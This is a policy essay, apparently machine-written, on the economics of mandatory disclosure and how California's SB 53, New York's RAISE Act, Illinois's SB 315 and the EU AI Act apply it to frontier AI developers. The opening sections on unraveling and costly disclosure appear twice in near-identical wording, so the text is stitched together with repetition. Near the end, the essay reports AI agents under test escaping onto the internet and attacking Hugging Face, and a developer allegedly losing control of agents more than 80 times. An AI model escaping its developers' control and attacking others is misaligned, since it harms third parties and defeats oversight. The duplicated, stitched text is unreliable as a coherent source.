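# Mandatory disclosure regimes across industries and their lessons for frontier AI regulation

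## What mandatory disclosure is and why voluntary disclosure falls short

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, to a regulator or to both. Under such duties, companies that sell shares to the public publish accounts, taxpayers declare their income, factories report what they release into air and water, drug companies post the results of clinical trials, and airlines report accidents. Operators of some hazardous plants must explain in writing why they believe the plant is safe. In each case, the party that must disclose knows something other people need to know and often has a reason to withhold it.

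California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish or report facts about their models and safety practices. The long and mixed record of older disclosure regimes is the best available guide to what these laws can achieve.

### Disclosure and other kinds of rule

A chemical plant illustrates how disclosure differs from other policy tools. A disclosure rule requires the owner to publish how many tonnes of a solvent escape each year, but on its own it lets the owner keep polluting as before, provided the published number is right. A performance standard limits the tonnes released. Liability makes the owner compensate people after the solvent injures them. Licensing requires the owner to get an authority's approval before opening the plant.

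Writers on AI policy draw similar distinctions. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) distinguish safety standards, measures that show regulators what developers are doing (such as disclosure duties and whistleblower protection), and enforcement, which could range from sanctions to licences. They think self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues treat disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four distinct proposals, but note that these categories are malleable. California's SB 53, for instance, blurs the line between disclosure and standards by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and penalising them for departing from it, which makes the framework close to a standard that the company wrote for itself.

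Disclosure duties also differ in what they require, when they apply, and who receives the information. Some require a figure at regular intervals, such as annual emissions or profits. Others apply when something happens, such as an accident, a security breach, or the release of a new product. A few require a plan or an argument, which is much harder to judge right or wrong than a number. A company may tell a regulator in confidence what it would never put on its website, and a doctor owes an explanation of an operation's risks only to the patient.

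### The argument that markets already do the job

A lawmaker considering a disclosure mandate might first ask whether firms would disclose voluntarily. In 1981, two economists made a strong argument that firms would.

Suppose ten sellers each have one item, with qualities from 1 to 10, and buyers will pay one dollar per point of quality. Each seller knows the quality of its own item and can prove it for free. Sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers cannot tell the silent sellers apart, so they offer each of them the average value of the silent group's items. At first everyone is silent, so the offer is $5.50. Items of quality 6 or higher are worth more than that, so their sellers disclose. The silent group now holds only qualities 1 to 5, so buyers lower their offer to $3, and the sellers of 4 and 5 would also do better by disclosing.

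| Qualities still silent | Price buyers offer for silence | Sellers who gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $5.50 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 1 to 5 | $3.00 | 4, 5 |
| 1 to 3 | $2.00 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | $1.00 | none |

Only the worst seller ends up silent, and buyers know exactly what that silence means. Economists call this process unraveling.

Full disclosure is a fairly obvious result when many sellers compete. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it also holds for a monopolist whose customers will never come back, the case in which a seller has most to gain from misleading people. Grossman's example is a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller claims "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed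 seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The interested party then does best to reveal everything.

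Grossman distinguished laws that require a statement from laws that forbid a false one. Where proof is free and readers are fully rational, the first kind adds nothing to the second, because market pressure already leads firms to disclose.

### Why silence survives

Milgrom stated that communication must cost nothing and that the decision-maker must be able to detect any withholding. Later work dropped these conditions one at a time.

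Robert Verrecchia's 1983 article *Discretionary Disclosure* examines what happens when disclosure has a cost. If each of the ten sellers must pay $2 to disclose, the sellers of 8, 9 and 10 still do so, followed by 7 and then 6. The process stops there because the seller of a 5 would clear $3 after the fee, which is what each seller in the silent group, now 1 to 5, gets anyway. Half the sellers stay silent, and buyers cannot tell a 5 from a 1. The cost can also be the harm from revealing information that rivals could use, which is the case Verrecchia had in mind and AI companies' most common reason for keeping technical details secret.

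In 1985, Ronald Dye looked at markets where buyers are unsure whether the seller has the information at all. Suppose twenty sellers have items worth $1 to $10, two at each whole-dollar value, and only one of each pair has tested its item. The ten untested sellers have nothing to disclose. Tested sellers with items worth $5 or more disclose their results. Those with items worth $1 to $4 stay silent and pass for untested, so buyers pay about $4.64, the average value of the undisclosed items, even for one worth $1. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes no result on whether its model helps people make biological weapons may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it. A law can remove this ambiguity by requiring the test as well as the report, but only where a usable test exists. Guha and colleagues note that AI disclosure rules may demand information nobody can collect.

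Unraveling also depends on how readers interpret silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it or withhold it, but could not misreport it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If unraveling worked, silence would mean the number was 1. Instead, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders withheld numbers because doing so earned them more. How much they withheld tracked what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

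If buyers in the market of ten sellers make the same mistake and keep paying their first guess of $5.50 when a seller is silent, qualities 1 to 5 stay hidden and buyers overpay for them by $2.50 on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion where receivers got no repeated feedback. That is especially relevant to rare disasters, because people who buy the same kind of thing every week may learn what silence means, but nobody gets that sort of practice with catastrophes.

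Much of the harm that regulators worry about falls on people other than the buyer. The argument so far doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the person who suffers from bad quality is the one paying for it. A customer who buys solvent cares about its price and purity, but the people who breathe the fumes live next to the factory and buy nothing from it, so they can't respond to its silence by paying less. The same is true of the severe harm to public safety that Anderljung and colleagues had in view. A firm that pays for a model to write software has little reason to pay less because the developer was vague about biological weapons, since most of that risk falls on strangers. Even customers who assume the worst when a developer is silent would not start the unraveling here. I think this is the strongest reason to expect frontier developers to say too little about catastrophic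 risk unless a law makes them.

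## What mandatory disclosure is and why voluntary disclosure falls short

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, to a regulator or to both. Governments rely on it in many fields. Companies that sell shares to the public publish accounts, taxpayers declare their income, factories report what they release into air and water, drug companies post the results of clinical trials, and airlines report accidents. Operators of some hazardous plants must explain in writing why they believe the plant is safe. In each case, whoever must disclose has information that others need and often has a reason to withhold it.

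Lawmakers have now extended mandatory disclosure to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require them to publish or report facts about their models and safety practices. The long, mixed record of older disclosure regimes offers some guide to what these laws can achieve.

### Disclosure and other kinds of rule

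A chemical plant illustrates how disclosure differs from other forms of regulation. A disclosure rule requires the owner to publish an accurate figure for how many tonnes of a solvent escape each year, but on its own it does not limit that amount. A performance standard sets a limit. Liability makes the owner compensate people after the solvent injures them. Licensing prevents the owner from opening the plant until an authority approves it.

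Writers on AI policy draw similar distinctions. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) distinguish safety standards from measures that show regulators what developers are doing, such as disclosure duties and whistleblower protection, and from enforcement, which could range from sanctions to licences. They think self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues treat disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four distinct proposals, but note that these textbook categories are malleable. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for departing from it, which makes the framework close to a standard that the company wrote for itself.

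Disclosure duties also differ in what they require and when they apply. Some require a figure at regular intervals, such as annual emissions or profits. Others apply when an event occurs, such as an accident, a security breach or the release of a new product. A few require a plan or an argument, which is much harder to judge right or wrong than a number. Duties also differ in who receives the information. A company may tell a regulator in confidence what it would never publish, and a doctor has to explain the risks of an operation only to the patient.

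### The argument that markets already do the job

Before requiring disclosure, a lawmaker might ask whether firms would disclose voluntarily. In 1981, two economists made a strong argument that they would.

Suppose ten sellers each have one item, with qualities from 1 to 10, and buyers will pay one dollar per point of quality. Each seller knows its item's quality and can prove it for free. Sellers may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers cannot tell the silent sellers apart, so they offer each of them the average value of the silent group's items. At first everyone is silent and the offer is $5.50. Sellers with items of quality 6 or higher can get more by disclosing, so they do. Only qualities 1 to 5 remain in the silent group, so buyers lower their offer to $3. Sellers with items of quality 4 and 5 would then also get more by disclosing.

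| Qualities still silent | Price buyers offer for silence | Sellers who gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $5.50 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 1 to 5 | $3.00 | 4, 5 |
| 1 to 3 | $2.00 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | $1.00 | none |

Only the worst seller ends up silent, and buyers know exactly what that silence means. Economists call this process unraveling.

When many sellers compete, it is fairly obvious that they will disclose the quality of their products. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the same holds for a monopolist whose customers will never come back, even though such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. In Grossman's example, a box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller claims "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller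 with seven would have claimed seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, as a salesman does with a buyer or a regulated firm with a regulator. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anyone who withholds a fact does so because it is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best to reveal everything.

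Grossman distinguished laws that require firms to disclose information from laws that forbid false statements, and asked what the first kind adds to the second. It adds nothing if firms can prove their claims at no cost and readers are fully rational. Under those conditions, a law against fraud is enough, because market pressure leads firms to disclose the rest.

### Why silence survives

Milgrom stated that the result requires communication to cost nothing and the decision-maker to be able to detect any withholding. Later work dropped these conditions one at a time.

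Robert Verrecchia dealt with the cost of disclosure in a 1983 article, *Discretionary Disclosure*. Suppose the ten sellers again, but each must pay $2 to disclose. The sellers of 8, 9 and 10 still disclose, followed by 7 and then 6. The process stops there because the seller of a 5 would keep $3 after the fee, the same price the remaining sellers, 1 to 5, get by staying silent. Half the sellers never disclose, and buyers cannot tell a 5 from a 1. Firms can also be deterred by the harm they would suffer if rivals learned something useful, and much of what AI companies know about their own training methods would be useful to rivals.

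In 1985, Ronald Dye analyzed markets in which buyers don't know whether a seller has the information to disclose. Suppose twenty sellers have items worth $1 to $10, two at each value, and only one of each pair has tested its item. Tested sellers with items worth $5 or more disclose their results. Those with items worth $1 to $4 stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from the ten untested sellers. Buyers therefore pay about $4.64 for any undisclosed item, the average value of all fourteen. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes no result on whether its model helps people make biological weapons may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it. A law can address this by requiring developers to run the test and report the result, but only where a usable test exists. One problem Guha and colleagues identify with AI disclosure rules is that they may demand information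 nobody can collect.

Voluntary disclosure also depends on readers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it or withhold it, but could not misreport it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If unraveling worked, silence would mean that the number was 1. In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders withheld numbers in line with how they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

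If buyers in the market of ten sellers make the same mistake, sticking with their first guess and paying $5.50 when a seller discloses nothing, qualities 1 to 5 stay hidden and buyers overpay for them by $2.50 on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion where receivers got no repeated feedback. People who buy the same kind of thing every week may learn what a seller's silence means, but nobody gets that practice with rare disasters.

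The argument so far assumes that buyers bear the harm from bad quality, but much of what regulators worry about harms other people. A customer who buys solvent cares about its price and purity, while the people who breathe the fumes live next to the factory and buy nothing from it, so they cannot respond to the owner's silence by paying less. The severe harm to public safety that concerned Anderljung and colleagues has the same structure. A firm that pays for a model to write software has little reason to pay less because the developer was vague about biological weapons, since most of that risk falls on strangers. Even perfectly suspicious customers would not start the unraveling, which is probably the best reason to expect frontier developers to disclose too little about catastrophic risk when disclosure is voluntary.

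### How disclosure could change conduct

*Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes what must happen after information is published as a cycle between users and disclosers. Users must notice the information, understand it and act differently because of it, for example by buying elsewhere or selling their shares. The discloser must then notice the change, work out why it happened and find it worthwhile to improve. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door is an easy case because diners see it when they choose where to eat, they can go to another restaurant across the street, and the owner can see the empty tables. If any of these conditions is missing, the grade may change nothing.

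Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the cycle usually fails at the first step. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argued that people do not read most of the disclosures the law requires, do not understand much of what they do read, and seldom make better decisions as a result. Privacy policies and mortgage papers are familiar examples. Ben-Shahar and Schneider did not think shorter and plainer forms would solve the problem. They argued that lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks like action and costs the public budget almost nothing.

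The usual reply is that ordinary people don't need to read disclosures if experts do it for them. Few shareholders study a company's accounts, but analysts do, and their trades move the price that everyone else pays. This answers much of the objection where such experts exist and somebody acts on what they find, but it does little for a consent form that one patient sees once. AI disclosures are closer to company accounts because their likely readers are researchers, journalists, corporate customers and officials, and reading them is getting easier. One research team used an AI agent to find what six AI companies had published about themselves. Out of 100 topics per company, the agent missed information that people had found on an average of 8 and found more than they had on 13, though experts still had to weed out irrelevant results.

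### What AI companies disclose when they can choose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of voluntary disclosure in AI. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover what went into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself (including its capabilities and risks), and what happens after release. Two people score each company on each indicator, and the company can then contest the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third and newest edition, scored 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

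| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that filed their own report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

Transparency fairly clearly declined, but the fall from 58 to 41 is not a reliable measure of how much. Only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, the team made several of the others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Other evidence of a decline is firmer. The number of companies willing to fill in a report halved, and some stopped disclosing facts they had once given. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the training compute of its 2024 model (6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations) but not of its 2025 model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The scores describe models that were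 flagships in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for the new laws but do not show whether those laws work.

The companies' omissions fit the theory rather well. Twelve of the 13 published results on their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published those results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk findings could increase a company's exposure to lawsuits. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power the final training run used, and the developers whose models probably used the most were the least forthcoming about it. IBM's openness is only mildly encouraging, because IBM is not a leading developer and the model whose costs it described took about $10 million to build. Among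 the leading developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and the index team suspects that they want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

Customers seem to have some influence on what companies disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers can ask hard questions before signing a contract, which is roughly what unraveling requires. But four companies provide only weak evidence, and one firm that refused to take part said such transparency does not suit companies with business customers.

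Training compute is a useful case for testing why developers withhold information. Everyone knows that developers have the figure, so Dye's problem of outsiders not knowing whether a firm has the information does not arise, and publishing one number takes almost no effort. The remaining explanations are that developers fear helping competitors or that they face no penalty for saying nothing. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) contrasts the missing figures with recent promises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

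### Four questions for comparing regimes

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) asks what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information might inform. General calls for more transparency leave these questions largely open. The questions, together with the ways voluntary disclosure fails, suggest four points for comparing a tax return, a drug trial registry and an AI transparency report.

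Disclosure laws differ first in what they require a firm to state. A number with a fixed definition lets readers compare firms with each other and over time, while a duty to "describe" something lets each firm choose a flattering description. It also matters whether the law requires the firm to investigate, because otherwise the firm can avoid disclosing something by not finding out about it.

The value of a disclosure also depends on who can check it. In Grossman's example, buyers could count the apples. Very few people outside a frontier developer can rerun its risk tests. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce its tests. If nobody outside a company can check its statements, the law has to put someone inside who can, or find another party who has the same facts.

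For disclosure to work, there must also be a customer, investor, insurer, court or official who would act differently after reading it, in a way that affects the firm. Where the harm falls on third parties, that reader will seldom be the customer.

The last question is what penalty a firm faces for a false or missing statement. The two need separate rules, because a law against fraud punishes lying but not silence. Grossman and Milgrom could assume that nobody lies, but a regulator has to deter lying with penalties. It also has to make the penalty for silence greater than the harm the firm would suffer from disclosing its worst information.

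## What AI laws require frontier developers to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of its design and begin to apply in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, which is designed differently, has bound developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out steps they can take to comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS, found four measures common to all nine: developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and act to reduce those risks.

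### Why California chose disclosure

SB 53 succeeded a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, submit to outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems can do, and convened experts to advise on a replacement. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

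*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise needed to resolve this dilemma, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way of finding out what to regulate, because officials check what the companies say and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned.

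The legislature weakened the bill's provisions for verifying developers' claims more than those that rely on developers' word. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July version would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, state how far outsiders could reproduce their tests, and explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The committee also added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030. The enacted law has none of these requirements. On outside checks, it requires large developers only to say how far they involved third-party evaluators. New York's legislators dropped a similar audit requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS, while Illinois kept a yearly audit of whether developers follow the required procedures.

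### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500m | Same tests as California | Same tests as California | Companies with a model above 10^25 operations on the EU market; officials can add smaller models or exempt larger ones |
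| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Much as in California | Much as in California | Full framework; full model report before release; incident reports |
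| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | Similar to California's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
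| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

The American laws concentrate on very large disasters. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the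 same form. The EU rules are broader, extending to disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights, and the Code adds harmful manipulation to the risks that developers must assess.

SB 53 requires two levels of transparency report. Every frontier developer must disclose the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. This is roughly the information on a product label. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

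The European model report goes to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, before the model reaches the market. In it, the developer must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, which SB 53 does not require. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, while SB 53 is far less specific. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the regulator that it meets the Act's requirements in another adequate way.

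European officials receive more information than the public, and receive it sooner. In California, the public can read nearly everything the state routinely receives about a released model. The main exceptions are incident reports and the summaries on internal use, both of which are exempt from public-records requests.

### How a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, who reviews that decision before release, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A developer that breaks its published framework violates state law, and only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million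 per violation. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

California's law penalises a developer for breaking the commitments in its own framework but leaves it free to avoid making precise ones. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to two weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release, and the company skips the tests to meet a launch date. It has broken the law because it failed to follow its own framework, even though no general rule in California requires those tests. A competitor whose framework mentions only "appropriate testing" could skip the biologists without obviously breaching anything.

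A company can also change its commitments, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, and the wording seems to allow a company to work under a weaker version for up to a month before publishing it. The main restraint is publicity, since a developer that drops its promise of outside testing, for example, must give its reasons publicly to customers, employees and reporters.

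The law leaves much else undefined. The committee noted in its analysis of the July draft that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans, and the final text requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It doesn't specify any test that a developer must run or any result that would stop a release. Each developer decides in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The law also gives no method for counting violations, so a company that leaves four promised assessments out of one report may have committed one violation or four.

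### Who the laws cover

Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is the main test in all four regimes. A standard approximation for today's language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training corrects its errors. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the American line and twelve times the European one. With 1.5 × 10^13 tokens it would take 9 × 10^25 and seem to escape the American laws.

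SB 53 might still cover the model. The formula gives only the compute used in the first long phase of training. SB 53 also counts the compute developers use afterwards to refine the model, through further training on examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If this later training makes up 15 percent of the total, the model at 9 × 10^25 ends up at about 1.06 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cited industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent and noted that many observers expected the share to grow.

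Since leading developers rarely publish their training compute, outsiders have to infer who is covered. The definition includes any company that has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute, so a developer can owe duties before it has finished a model above the threshold, and a survey of released models can miss companies that are covered. OpenAI has published a framework under SB 53 and says that it complies. Anthropic, Google and xAI almost certainly also qualify as large frontier developers, and Meta probably does. By contrast, the published training compute for AI21 Labs' 2024 model is less than 1 percent of the Californian threshold and about 6 percent of the European one.

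Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed compute threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that European officials can respond by designating individual models below 10^25. California's July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. Under the enacted version, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year from January 2027, but the legislature must pass them. The department must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, and outsiders cannot currently verify training compute.

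### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is the wrong thing to measure, however often legislatures update the threshold. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to work through problems at length before answering. It performed better when it used more computing power to answer, an improvement that training compute does not measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

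Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it spent generating artificial training data, repeating part of a run that crashed, or trying a technique that didn't help. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. SB 53 specifies how to treat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not these other cases. States could adopt different rules for them, and a company near the threshold has a strong incentive to choose the counting method that keeps it below.

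One proposal would place duties on companies, triggered by something like yearly spending on AI research or on compute. Only about five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so the list of covered companies would be short and fairly stable even as the technology changed. Company-level duties would also suit risks that aren't tied to any one released model. Dangerous behaviour may first appear during training, an employee might sabotage a safety system, and a stolen research idea could matter as much as stolen weights. Banking and insurance law already work in much this way, supervising firms because their products change too quickly to regulate one at a time.

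A small company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model and still fall below a spending threshold, just as it would fall below a compute threshold. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation. Spending is also hard to define. A retailer or social network can spend billions on systems that rank products and advertisements, and someone would have to decide which part of that counts. But spending is easier to verify, because accountants already examine what large companies spend, while hardly anyone outside an AI company can check how many operations went into a training run.

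California combined the two ideas by applying its heavier duties only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. The revenue test spares small firms, but it also means that a laboratory funded by investors and selling nothing could train one of the most powerful models without counting as a large developer. It would have to file incident reports and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it would not have to produce a framework or summaries of internal risk. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so California could not use them to fine such a laboratory even for failing to report an incident. A spending test would close this gap. The best design is probably a spending test for established companies, with a compute test as a backstop for newcomers.

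### The first year of SB 53

OpenAI's compliance is the best documented, because a watchdog group compared the company's releases with its promises. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The company promised to assess each new model in four categories and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU Code uses the same four, so OpenAI may be using one document to comply with both laws.

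The Midas Project, the watchdog, looked for the tiers in the system cards for three OpenAI releases, the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the cards contained any. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had placed Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project said the older framework has no assessment of loss of control and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer framework explains how its safety practices fit particular regulations.

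If the Midas Project has the facts right, its complaint is strongest on loss of control, where no other published assessment could substitute for the missing one. It is weaker on cyber risk, where readers did get a rating, though under a different scheme. OpenAI might also argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, although a large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments made under its framework and their results. Three releases with four missing tiers each could amount to three violations or twelve, for a maximum penalty of $3 million or $12 million. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had made a commitment specific enough to check, which may give other companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

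The summaries on internal use are much harder to assess. The Office of Emergency Services receives them through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries. Outsiders may never learn how many companies filed them or whether anyone in the state government found them useful.

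In July 2026, in the year's most serious known event, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

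California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law in its caption. SB 53 could still matter, because California courts can treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company had failed to follow its internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, a year of mandatory disclosure had not given the Attorney General a full account of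 the kind of event that SB 53 was meant to reveal.

Four advocacy groups had brought a private case on the public's behalf a few days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Because only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, the groups too relied on unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own statements. One comes from the registration document for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company had to warn investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

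Two policy institutes reviewed the state laws that autumn, and both broadly approved. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October, John Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defence of flexible frameworks, but it does not explain why the law should leave them largely unchecked. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, called SB 53 a critical first step but said California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They left open which companies such laws should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organizations affected by the law: one writer joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined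 Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, joined OpenAI.

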